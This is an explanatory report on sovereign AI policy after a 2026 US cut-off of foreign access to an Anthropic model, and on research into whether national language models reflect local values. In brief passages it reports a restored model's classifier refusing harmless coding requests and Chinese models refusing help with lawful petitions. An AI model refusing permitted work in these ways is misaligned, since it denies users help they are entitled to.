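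On 16 June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced €655 million for AI. "We cannot rely on tools developed by foreign powers," he said, according to Reuters' *France to invest €655 million in AI, set up common chatbot* (2026). The government said it would expand a trial of an assistant built on Mistral's models from 10,000 civil servants to a million. Lecornu also said France should avoid foreign tools to protect state data, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026).

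Lecornu also said that France's domestic intelligence agency would replace Palantir, the American company whose contract it had extended six months earlier, with the French company ChapsVision. The government gave no timetable, and Palantir described its three-year contract as "fully in force" (Molle, 2026, *French spy service drops Palantir in favour of French company, says Lecornu*). ChapsVision had won its first contract from the agency in 2024, so the June order may have sped up a change already under way. The new money was small compared with the €109 billion of investment announced at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, a figure the deputy Antoine Valentin cites in a question to the government, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*.

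France was also trying to regain access to the American models. On 17 June President Emmanuel Macron met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the G7 summit in Evian, and Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that he explored access through "trusted partners". His finance minister, Roland Lescure, told the National Assembly that the American order might backfire, since it had made companies everywhere do without the model (Albertini, 2026, *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*). In the same exchange, Lescure praised a European "third way" of regulating AI that protects the most vulnerable. That is closer to an argument about values, but he then returned to defence and said that France must depend only on itself there.

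India is Anthropic's second-largest market. Within two days of the order, Indians were proposing an annual fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) and wider use of open-source and Chinese models, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). *Govt to double down on indigenous AI infra development* (Free Press Journal) reported that the government had asked its policy think tank, Niti Aayog, to find gaps in India's AI strategy. That report relayed an Economic Times story that cited an unnamed source.

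India's IT ministry began testing critical government software with other AI models while still asking for Mythos 5. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, estimated that these models were 60 to 70 percent as capable as Mythos. Indian companies considered running China's GLM-5.2 and Qwen on their own machines. Gupta quotes a consultant who warned that Washington might read this as a geopolitical signal.

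It is harder to say what India has built in response to the events of June. The 20 model projects it announced in August came from a call for proposals that had opened in January 2025. In November the state-supported company Sarvam announced a service for running open-weight models, several of them Chinese. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan) reports that people asked whether a company with subsidised chips should be building a business on foreign models. An Indian company that runs Chinese models on machines in India protects its customers against another American cut-off, but it does much less to develop an Indian model industry.

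### The American "full stack"

The June order also undercut an American sales campaign. In July 2025 President Trump had signed an executive order to promote exports of the American AI "stack": chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries, and the Commerce Department selects priority packages, which can then receive help from federal lenders and trade agencies. The July order is meant to spread American technology, standards and governance models, and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI developed by America's adversaries.

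This is a serious offer for a government without engineers or much money. One group of suppliers can deliver a working system that uses better models than the country could train, possibly with a cheap loan. American officials promoted the offer in New Delhi in February 2026 as compatible with sovereignty.

Buyers doubt its reliability because the exports remain subject to American export controls, the kind of law Washington used in June. The June order covered all foreign nationals, even those from members of Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance that India had joined at the New Delhi summit and that already included Britain, Japan and South Korea. Nikhil Narendran, an Indian lawyer whom Gupta quotes, wants India to seek treatment as an ally, or at least clear rules for trusted partners, so that access would not depend on Washington's discretion. American chip policy had also changed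 quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most countries, including India and Switzerland, and the Trump administration dropped them in May.

A buyer's risk of losing access depends on what it buys. An American company can switch off a hosted model within hours, and the French council warns that hosting it in France would not prevent this. A chip embargo works more slowly because installed chips keep running. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, points out that France fully controls ASGARD, its supercomputer for military AI, but that the American company Hewlett-Packard designed the machine and it uses Nvidia chips. An embargo would make it hard to expand or replace. If a package includes downloadable weights, the buyer can keep that version of the model indefinitely.

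The American government acted on a security concern, the interruption lasted less than three weeks and older models kept working throughout. But a hospital or tax office choosing a supplier for ten years also has to consider that another order could interrupt access again. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, says that such control over access may increase American leverage for a while but encourages allies to reduce their dependence.

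### China's draft export controls

China, whose open-weight models look like a good alternative, is preparing export controls of its own. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key infrastructure. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

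Beijing's draft rules would restrict deploying models that contain controlled technology abroad, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately, while the consultation ran until 15 November.

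A country that has built on Qwen can therefore keep its model and probably adapt other versions already released, but it can be less sure of getting the next one. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba and other companies about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The draft is also awkward for anyone seeking independence, because it would leave hosted services, which a supplier can switch off, unregulated while regulating some of the transfers that would let a customer run a model itself. The open-source exemption matters because it leaves most of those transfers unrestricted for now.

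### Which explanation fits what states do?

Each explanation predicts somewhat different choices:

| Choice | If foreign values matter most | If access matters most | If domestic industry matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Local text, post-training and tests of answers | Computing at home and a backup model | Support for domestic companies, even if foreign products are better |
| Base model | None from a country whose values the state rejects | Any good open-weight model | None, or a domestic one |
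| Foreign systems | Only with control over their answers | Yes, with several suppliers and a fallback | Only where no domestic company can do the job |

Spending suggests that states care more about access or industry than about values, since most new sovereign AI projects are for infrastructure, although work on values is cheap. Ownership is better evidence of whether a state wants secure access or a domestic industry. India can convert part of its support for Socket AI into shares, and the EU wants to give bidders credit for using European components. Neither measure is necessary for a secure supply. By contrast, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, responded to the June order by proposing that Europe pool computing with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, which would protect against a loss of access without favouring a national champion.

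Countries' choices of base model mostly fit the explanation that they fear foreign control of access. Many built on Llama, and several partners of the United States now use Qwen. Qwen would be a strange choice for a state that mainly feared foreign political values, given how Chinese models answer questions about China. Taiwan, which worries about China, is the clearest exception. Motives are harder to infer when a country trains its models from scratch. South Korea's ban on foreign parameters was probably meant both to protect against the end of open releases and to make Korean companies learn to build models.

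Purchases of foreign systems count against any simple version of the access explanation. Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI less than five months after Washington showed that it could stop foreigners from using American models. India and France kept asking for the models they had just lost. A careful buyer might well use the best system available and keep a weaker one in reserve, so these cases can still fit the explanation. But that makes the explanation hard to disprove, because almost any purchase fits if the buyer has a backup. China's blocking of ChatGPT is easier to interpret and fits the values explanation well.

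India is the most useful comparison because its government has faced both problems. When Gemini gave an answer about Modi that the government disliked in 2024, the government threatened Google and wrote an advisory. When Washington cut off Fable 5 in 2026, India tested substitutes and looked for gaps in domestic capacity. India is only one country, and the two cases differed in other ways, but the pattern plausibly holds elsewhere. Outside China, fear of losing access and hopes for local industry seem to explain most of what governments build, while objections to values appear more in what they regulate.

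### Why a state may object to a model and still build on it

A government that adapts a foreign base model may still worry about foreign values. Using the model saves money, and officials may dislike only a few hundred of its answers. Similarly, an education ministry could translate a foreign history textbook and rewrite the chapter on its own country's war of independence. Translating the book would not mean that the ministry approved of the original chapter.

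Qatar did something like this when its team acted on the country's objection by adding religious tools and a cultural filter to Google's Gemma. Further training could still miss something, since a ministry that tests only for religious errors could easily overlook a slant about Taiwan.

### Changing the content or changing who controls it

If a state objected to the values in a specification, negotiators could change the text. India might ask for even treatment of politicians, and Qatar for local rules on recipes with alcohol. Other governments could refuse, but the dispute would still be about wording.

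One objection to depending on a foreign AI system is that someone else controls it. Even if Fable 5 had followed a specification that France, India and the United States had all approved word for word, the June order would still have disabled it. France would have needed weights it could keep, a second supplier, or some say over when a shutdown is justified. A specification could include a promise not to withdraw a model without notice, but the promise would have to bind companies and governments rather than the model, and an American company would still have to obey an order from the US government.

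If France ran a capable French model, it could apply the same specification as everyone else and no longer worry about Washington's next directive.

The two objections overlap, however. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a classifier trained while working with the US government, and the classifier refused more harmless coding requests from users in Paris and Delhi as well as in Washington. No foreign government had agreed to the change. A state could therefore approve every clause of a specification and still refuse to sign it, because another government could change how the model applies it.

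## Do national models express local values?

Jensen Huang's case for sovereign AI assumes that a model trained on a country's data absorbs that country's culture. Researchers have tested this by asking models and people the same questions, and most of the results count against it. On questions about values, Indian models' answers are no closer to Indians' answers than foreign models' are. Chinese models answer questions about personal morality more like Americans than like Chinese people. The evidence covers only a few countries, though, and many of the models are small or have since been replaced.

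### Language, knowledge and values

A model can fit a country in its language, its knowledge or its values. For example, a model with good language skills can describe an Indian dinner in fluent Hindi. If it also has cultural knowledge, it will correctly say that many Indians find it rude to pass the salt with the left hand. To match Indians' values as well, it would have to give the answers they give, in roughly the same proportions, when asked how much such manners matter or whether children should have to learn them.

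Unlike most test questions about language and knowledge, questions about values don't have right answers, so researchers need to know how people in the country answered them. Most use the World Values Survey, which since 1981 has asked people in about 120 countries about religion, family, politics and work, or the Pew Research Center's opinion polls. They put the same questions to a model, often many times because its answers vary, and calculate how far its answers are from the population's.

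One way to do this is to compare the full spread of answers. Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026), in *Fluent but Foreign*, took 94 questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question they calculated a similarity, Sim, between two sets of answers. It is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so identical sets of answers score 1. A model's lean is then:

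lean = (Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)) ÷ (1 − Sim(India, US))

The division adjusts for how much the two countries disagree on that question. A lean of +1 is fully Indian, −1 is fully American and 0 is neutral. Suppose Indian and American answers have a similarity of 0.50. A model whose answers have a similarity of 0.50 to India's and 0.61 to America's then has a lean of −0.22.

Another method puts models and countries on the same map. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten World Values Survey questions to map countries on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religious belief, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which prioritize individual freedom. India falls on the traditional and survival sides. A researcher can ask a model the same ten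 questions, plot its position and measure its distance from any country.

### How steady are the measurements?

These scores depend heavily on the situation in the question. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) gave twenty models, several of them Russian, 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. The scenarios covered seven topics and put the model in one of four roles. The study counted how often a model chose the more secular option, or the more "emancipative" one, which favours personal choice and equality over obedience.

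The models chose the secular or emancipative option 80 percent of the time on average when they judged somebody else's behaviour, and 57 percent when they acted as a person's agent. The topic mattered nearly as much, with 76 percent for family and 55 percent for science. A-vibe, one of the Russian models, moved by half the length of the secular scale between its two most different roles.

The models' ranking was steadier than their scores, at least at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales. But models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places between roles, and the Russian model T-Lite went from 19th to 4th on one scale. Eleven of the models were also tested in Russian, which changed their scores by only 3 or 4 percentage points on average and left the ranking mostly unchanged.

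So a report that a model is "62 percent secular" means little unless we know the questions, whereas a model that scores near the secular end in every role probably does lean secular. Didenko and colleagues did not reword GYROval's scenarios, although they cite research in which rewording changed the rankings on other tests. They also kept the two options in a fixed order, nearly always with the secular or emancipative one second, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look more secular than it is. Because no people answered the scenarios, the test cannot show whether Russian models answer more like Russians than American models do.

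### Do the leading models lean one way?

The largest comparison of models with people suggests that national models do express local values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It used 60 everyday chatbot requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing, instead of survey questions. Each participant chose a favourite from four answers to each of 20 requests. The researchers had prepared three of the answers, one at each end of a value scale and one in between. The fourth was the usual answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

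The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same requests freely. GPT-4o judged where each answer belonged on Inglehart and Welzel's two scales. (On the prepared answers, for which the researchers knew the correct label, it was right 80 to 91 percent of the time.)

People's preferences varied widely in every country, but the models' answers did not. In English, all 21 models' answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side, and their range included only 41 percent of people's preference scores. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

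The American participants also varied widely, so calling this lean "American" would be slightly wrong. A devout Texan who writes to a chatbot about a death in the family may find its secular advice as foreign as a devout Brazilian would.

Normally, only 15 percent of the models' sets of four answers included a traditional one. When the researchers asked for four answers that represented "diverse values", 60 percent did. The lean away from traditional answers is therefore a default that a developer could change.

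In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3. They asked each model 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 countries, from Jordan to Mexico. They asked every question in the country's language in four ways: without mentioning the country, saying that the user came from there, telling the model to answer as a person from there, and asking it to predict what such a person would say. They measured the gap between the model's answer and the country's survey answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

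When the researchers asked in plain English, the average gap ranged from 0.31 to 0.37 across models. Asking in the local language barely changed the gap, and made Qwen3's answers slightly worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. It cut GPT-5.4's gap from 0.34 to 0.27, but Claude's by only 0.02. Most of the improvement was on religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions stayed difficult.

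The gap could never reach zero, because the model gave one answer and people within a country disagree. A gap also doesn't show which way a model leans, so this study doesn't confirm the finding of Zhang and colleagues. The study does show that a model can know a population's values without expressing them in its own answers. GPT-5.4 can predict a population's answers better than it reproduces them when the only cue is the language of the question. That may be reasonable, since a person who writes in Arabic isn't necessarily devout.

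### What national models know about their countries

A national model should at least be accurate about its own country. Chae and colleagues tested ten models in six languages, with 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language, drawn from citizenship tests, school exams and similar sources. In one Korean question, the models had to pick the festival that was not among the four main holidays of the Joseon dynasty.

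OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 87.6 percent on the Korean questions, and Naver's Korean model, HyperClovaX, scored 71.7. GPT-4o may simply be a more capable model. HyperClovaX still beat the large French and Chinese models by about 15 points, so its Korean training probably helped. Another Korean model, LG's Exaone, scored highest of the small models in Korean.

GPT-4o led except on the Chinese questions, where it scored 81.7 percent and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 85.3. A version of Qwen2 about a tenth of the size got the same score as Qwen2-72B, which is odd if the questions measure depth of knowledge. The questions came from C-Eval, a public test that Alibaba uses to evaluate its models, so familiarity with that kind of question may explain part of the result.

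Chae and colleagues also asked native speakers to rate the models' writing from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had produced it. In Korean, HyperClovaX and GPT-4o were almost equally fluent when answering questions about customs, at 4.5 and 4.4, but GPT-4o's answers were a better cultural fit, by 4.8 to 4.3. When continuing a passage from a Korean novel, HyperClovaX was the better fit, by 4.7 to 4.3. There were only 15 raters across all six languages, so a difference of half a point could reflect one person's taste.

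Developers who adapted a foreign base model gained even less. The next table combines Chae and colleagues' Thai and Norwegian results with Agarwal and colleagues' results on 46 questions about Indian culture, such as which god Hindus worship as a monkey.

| Base model | National or regional model | Questions about | Base model's score | Adapted model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | India | 57% | 45% |
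| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | India | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | India | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | India | 81% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | Typhoon | Thailand | 47% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | Nordic-Llama3 | Norway | 62% | 61% |

Only Aryabhatta improved. Differences of a point or two are too small to matter, but a developer who trained a model on Thai text would hope for a clear improvement.

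The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Indian models. Their developers often started from a base model, whereas Agarwal and colleagues compared the Indian models with versions that Meta, Google or Mistral had already trained to follow instructions. The researchers counted unusable replies as wrong, so poor post-training could be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

That is unlikely to explain Sarvam-M's worst result. On 29 questions about Indian etiquette, its Mistral base scored 61 percent and Sarvam-M scored 35 percent, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing among three options. Yet Sarvam-M did slightly better than its base on American etiquette, so it could evidently follow the format. Its further training seems to have damaged the French model's existing ability to answer questions about Indian etiquette.

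Chae and colleagues also found that some adapted models had weaker safeguards than their base models.

### Do Indian models share Indian values?

Agarwal and colleagues compared six Indian models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, with six global ones, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. On the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any Indian model was. Under some other prompts, Sarvam-M was closer to the average Indian than the average American was, but the Mistral model it is built on was closer still.

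The 94 opinion questions gave a similar result. Three of the six Indian models leaned clearly towards American answers, and the other three were close to neutral. Sarvam-M leaned further towards the United States (−0.22) than its base model did. When asked in Hindi, only two models leaned reliably towards India, by 0.07 and 0.04.

One of the questions was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 30 percent said it would be very good and 17 percent very bad. Among Americans, 63 percent said very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 percent, which reflects the majority American view with almost none of the dissent, so it represented neither country accurately. Many Indians would still prefer that answer, and a government might reasonably want its model to defend elected government regardless of public opinion.

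Survey questions make a model choose from a list, but most people don't use models that way. So Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to write short pieces about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for a holiday. Some wrote unaided, while others got suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed.

The essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly more similar to the unaided ones than those written with GPT-4o were (0.575 compared with 0.559). When the subject was food or a public figure, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. It did better on festivals, usually suggesting Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs.

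For another group, the researchers added a standing instruction that the user was Indian. All of Sarvam-M's first suggestions then became Indian, although the prose still read like a travel brochure, with "spices that tell a story". The one-line instruction made the model choose Indian food and celebrities, which its Indian training had not done.

### Do Chinese models share Chinese values?

India's developers had little money and mostly used foreign base models. China is a better test of what a country can do with more resources, because its companies train large models from scratch, have a lot of Chinese text and must follow official content rules.

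Haslett and colleagues used 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex can be justified, on a scale from 1 to 10. They compared the models' ratings with those of 2,808 Chinese people and 2,357 Americans. Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers first adjusted each set of ratings for its average and spread. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each model's ratings and each person's, which is 1 if the two sets rise and fall together exactly, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

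On average, the models were 0.30 less similar to Chinese people than to Americans. This gap was just 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese national, also narrowed it only a little.

A few questions accounted for much of the difference. Chinese participants found homosexuality and casual sex harder to justify than Americans did, and found corporal punishment and wrongly claiming government benefits easier to justify. On all four, the models' answers were closer to the Americans' answers. The Chinese models even rated homosexuality slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

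This calculation excludes five of the twenty models because they refused to answer some questions, such as the one about abortion. All twenty answered another questionnaire, on the moral weight of things like care, loyalty and authority, and again their answers were more like the Americans'. A model's country of origin made no detectable difference to its answers on that questionnaire. However, the questionnaire is a poor guide to Chinese values, because even the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, though the models' tilt toward American answers was far stronger.

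The 19 survey questions are mostly about personal conduct. A few, such as those on terrorism and political violence, touch on politics, but none is about China's government, so the results don't conflict with the evidence that Chinese models avoid or slant political subjects. China's official tests cover subversion and the nation's image, but not whether a model approves of divorce. Chinese models differ most from American ones on the subjects that the state makes developers test. This suggests that a government can change a model's answers if it specifies what it wants and checks the results, and that local ownership alone has much less effect.

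### Newer models, and what a survey misses

Most of the national models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, October 2026) included newer ones: two from Japan, two from South Korea and a version of Singapore's SEA-LION. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in two standard questionnaires about values for the study. They also answered concrete questions on subjects such as family and work, and ranked the values behind each answer.

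Yao and colleagues set a realistic target for the models by measuring how closely a random group of participants from a country matched all of that country's participants. The models fell well short of it. Telling a model which culture to represent helped, but a substantial gap remained for the regional models, for leading general models such as GPT-5.5, and for models the researchers had trained on cultural data. Most simulated answers were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what they personally valued, so a model told to answer as a Korean may reflect perceived Korean norms better than Koreans' own values.

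The study also raises doubts about using surveys as the standard. A person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values that person would rank higher in a concrete situation about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For example, participants ranked independence well above conformity for personal life choices but below it for questions of law and rights. A model could match a country's survey answers perfectly and still give advice that people there found strange.

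This weakens every result that rests on survey questions alone, including the Chinese one. The Indian essays and the chatbot requests used by Zhang and colleagues don't have this problem, because the models wrote freely. Both still showed a mismatch with many local users, so the survey format is less likely to have produced the whole pattern.

### Where the lean comes from

Agarwal and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of local text. Almost all the Indian developers used post-training data that was either translated from English or tiny compared with the base model's training text. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English examples and added a little original Hindi, such as 6,000 how-to articles. A translated example can teach a model Hindi grammar, but the question and the idea of a good answer still come from an English speaker.

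Building on an existing base model makes the imbalance towards English worse, because a small amount of Hindi training does little to offset the base model's mostly English training. Sarvam-M resembled its French base model on several tests, which fits this explanation. But Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have trained from scratch, also leaned towards American opinion. The Chinese models did the same on moral questions, although China has plenty of text in its own language.

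Part of the cause must therefore be something that developers in every country share. Haslett and colleagues offer several possibilities, which they call speculation because companies keep their training data secret. About half the text on the web is in English, so developers everywhere collect much of the same material. Some may train their models on answers from American models. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of this, and DeepSeek's model has sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. Finally, developers commonly train models to be "harmless", and their idea of harm may be closer to an American's. In the questionnaire on moral priorities, care for others ranked highest for both the models and the American participants, while the Chinese participants gave it only average importance.

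Zhang and colleagues have experimental evidence for another shared cause. In post-training, developers often have a model write several answers to a request, ask people which they prefer and train the model on their choices. If all the answers are secular, a religious person cannot express a religious preference. The researchers struggled to move a model towards particular values with any of four common methods that use such data, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Every method worked much better when a single model wrote four deliberately contrasting answers.

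A national developer could hire thousands of Indian reviewers and still learn little about Indian values, because the reviewers would be choosing among four answers that all express much the same outlook. Fixing this only requires a different prompt when generating the answers.

### Does this weaken the case for national models?

It weakens Huang's version of the cultural case. A government that paid for a foreign base model and some translated text probably did not get a model with its people's values, and may have lost some of the base model's knowledge. In 2024, GPT-4o was a better choice than HyperClovaX for correct answers about Korean history.

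Supporters of national models can reply that foreign models have the same fault. If leading developers all produce models with a similar outlook, a country cannot solve the problem by switching supplier, and somebody has to pay for local text and tests. Agarwal and colleagues take roughly this view. They see the small Indian models as prototypes, and want developers to collect untranslated writing and test for cultural fit before spending on larger versions. The study did not cover the newer models that Sarvam, India's best-known developer, trained from scratch, so its results may already be out of date for that company.

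The reply makes a persuasive case for local data but a less persuasive one for a national model, because a foreign company could train on the same text and use the same tests. It would have good commercial reasons to do so for Hindi or Korean, but much weaker ones for a language with few paying users. Public money would help most with those languages, but so far governments are mostly spending it on infrastructure.

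These findings hardly matter to a government that mainly fears losing access to AI. Sarvam-M will keep running on Indian machines if the US government cuts off access to American models, even if its suggestions for celebrating Independence Day follow American customs.

Many national models need not mean many sets of values, which matters for a global specification. A specification that followed the preferences of the world's population might require Indian and Chinese developers to change their models' default answers about religion and family almost as much as American developers. Compliance would be hard to check, because a model's score on a values test can move by 20 points or more when the topic or the model's role changes. The specification would therefore have to specify the situations to test as well as the values to measure.

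## Does a national model speak for its people or its government?

Supporters of national models can appeal to self-determination to answer the finding that these models rarely express local values. They can argue that what matters is who decides how a model behaves, and that a people may prefer to make those decisions itself even if a foreign company would make them better. This argument works only if the government making the decisions can claim to speak for its people.

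### Makers and takers

The UN Charter affirms the "self-determination of peoples", and two 1966 human rights covenants add that all peoples may "freely determine their political status". Much of the world now uses chatbots to learn about history, law and the news. Staff at OpenAI and Google write the rules for their companies' models, and Kenyans, for example, did not elect them. If a people may decide what its schools teach, it can plausibly also decide how these systems behave.

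Americans could make much the same complaint. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) discusses the written principles, or "constitution", that Anthropic uses to train its model Claude. It argues that a constitution written privately by a company has a "political community deficit", and that the public should write it instead.

In *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015), the political philosopher Anna Stilz explains why good rule by outsiders can still be wrong. She imagines a reformed colonial government that protects its subjects' basic rights. If self-determination were only a remedy for injustice, those subjects would have no complaint, yet most people think they would still have one. She argues that people want to be "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them, and that they need to be able to affirm those institutions as a shared project. On this view,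 a foreign model could be accurate, polite and well informed about Kenya, and Kenyans could still object that they had no part in making it.

The comparison with colonial rule is loose, though, because colonial governments used police to enforce their rule. Stilz (2024), in *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, says that self-determination protects people from "alien coercion", meaning coercion unrelated to their own judgements and values. She does not count persuasion or mutually beneficial offers as interference. By that definition, nobody is coercing a Kenyan who can choose whether to use ChatGPT. The self-determination argument has more force when people cannot avoid a system, for instance because a ministry uses it to decide benefit claims. It can also count against people's own government, since a state that blocks foreign chatbots and allows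 only approved ones is itself using coercion.

### When can a government claim to speak for its people?

Stilz thinks that a state's right to run its own affairs comes entirely from the interests of its members. The state must earn that right by protecting basic rights and representing commitments that its citizens share. Citizens must also be free to speak, associate and dissent, because otherwise nobody can tell what those commitments are. A government weakens its claim to set rules for chatbots when those rules lead them to refuse help with lawful petitions, as Chinese models did in the tests described earlier.

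China's government could reply that this is a liberal standard and that it has its people's support. Stilz does not insist on Western-style elections, but she requires evidence that people endorse their constitution and can remove officials who lose their support. Chinese citizens report high trust in their government in surveys, but people who risk punishment for criticism may not answer frankly, and citizens have no obvious way to remove the Party.

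Even a freely elected government does not share all its citizens' opinions. Stilz writes that she voted for John Kerry in the 2004 US presidential election but accepted that George W. Bush should take office because she was committed to the procedure that chose him. A people can therefore govern itself while disagreeing about nearly everything except the procedure, so a government may have the authority to make rules for a model even if its opinions are not the people's.

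Stilz also rejects the nationalist theory that each culture should have its own state. She argues that a government that privileges one culture devalues its other citizens, and she favours bilingual schooling and a multicultural approach to official history. Her view fits badly with Jensen Huang's idea that a national model codifies "your culture", which assumes that each country has only one. The philosopher David Miller objects that theories like hers cannot explain which people belong to the "self" in self-determination without implicitly relying on the political identities they reject. He has a point, since Scots who reject the authority of the British Parliament usually do so because they think of themselves as Scottish. But if a shared identity makes a group a people, it matters how much its members have in common.

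### How much do values differ within a country?

Researchers usually answer this by dividing up the variance, a measure of how spread out people's answers are. Suppose two people in country A rate the importance of tradition at 3 and 7 out of 10, and two people in country B rate it at 5 and 9. The averages are 5 and 7, and the average for all four people is 6. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

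- Each person is 2 points from their own country's average, so the variance within countries is 4.
- Each country's average is 1 point from the overall average, so the variance between countries is 1.
- The total is 5, of which 80 percent lies within countries and 20 percent between them.

The national averages differ by two points, but if we pick one person at random from each country, there is a one in four chance that the person from country A cares more about tradition.

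Published estimates are often close to this example. In 2016 Taras, Steel and Kirkman combined 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, such as individualism, and found that about 80 percent of the variation was within countries. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three other datasets: Schwartz's survey of students and teachers in 67 countries, a survey of representative samples in 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that the evidence refutes strong claims about the power of culture.

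Inglehart and Welzel, whose cultural map many AI researchers use, argued the opposite in 2010, writing that differences between nations "dwarf" those within them. The choice of questions probably explains part of the disagreement. Their map relies on questions about subjects such as God and abortion, which Swedes and Pakistanis answer very differently. Fischer and Schwartz asked about broader priorities, and most people everywhere value kindness. So a government has a better case for saying that its people differ from other peoples on religion than on honesty or helpfulness.

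The psychologist Patricia Greenfield expects cities, schools and the internet to make countries more alike and people within each country less alike. She therefore thinks Fischer and Schwartz would probably have found something different decades earlier (Greenfield, 2013). This is a prediction from her theory, since she had no comparable surveys from that period.

The best evidence about chatbots specifically is the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues. In every country, the typical participant preferred fairly balanced answers, but a substantial share fell into each of the four groups formed by pairing secular or traditional values with self-expression or survival values. A model tuned to the average Brazilian would therefore disappoint many Brazilians, even though it would suit many French people.

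### The American order against "woke AI"

Democracies set official lines too. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), signed on 23 July, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", means giving accurate answers and indicating uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

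The order criticises a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope and the Founding Fathers in images. Many supporters of diversity programmes found such pictures absurd too. But the order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts of DEI. Americans disagree about how much systemic racism exists in their country, so treating the concept as dogma favours one side.

The neutrality rule might still allow a model with an openly declared slant. It bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions.

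The White House budget office, OMB, turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI". Every supplier must provide:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a technical summary of the model, system or data
- guidance for users
- a way to report answers that break the principles

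An agency may also ask for the standing instructions, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as paired questions on political subjects. It can ask what training took place abroad and what the supplier changed to comply with another government's regulations. A supplier that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract, and under the order the supplier should then pay for the model's removal. The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages compliance, and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

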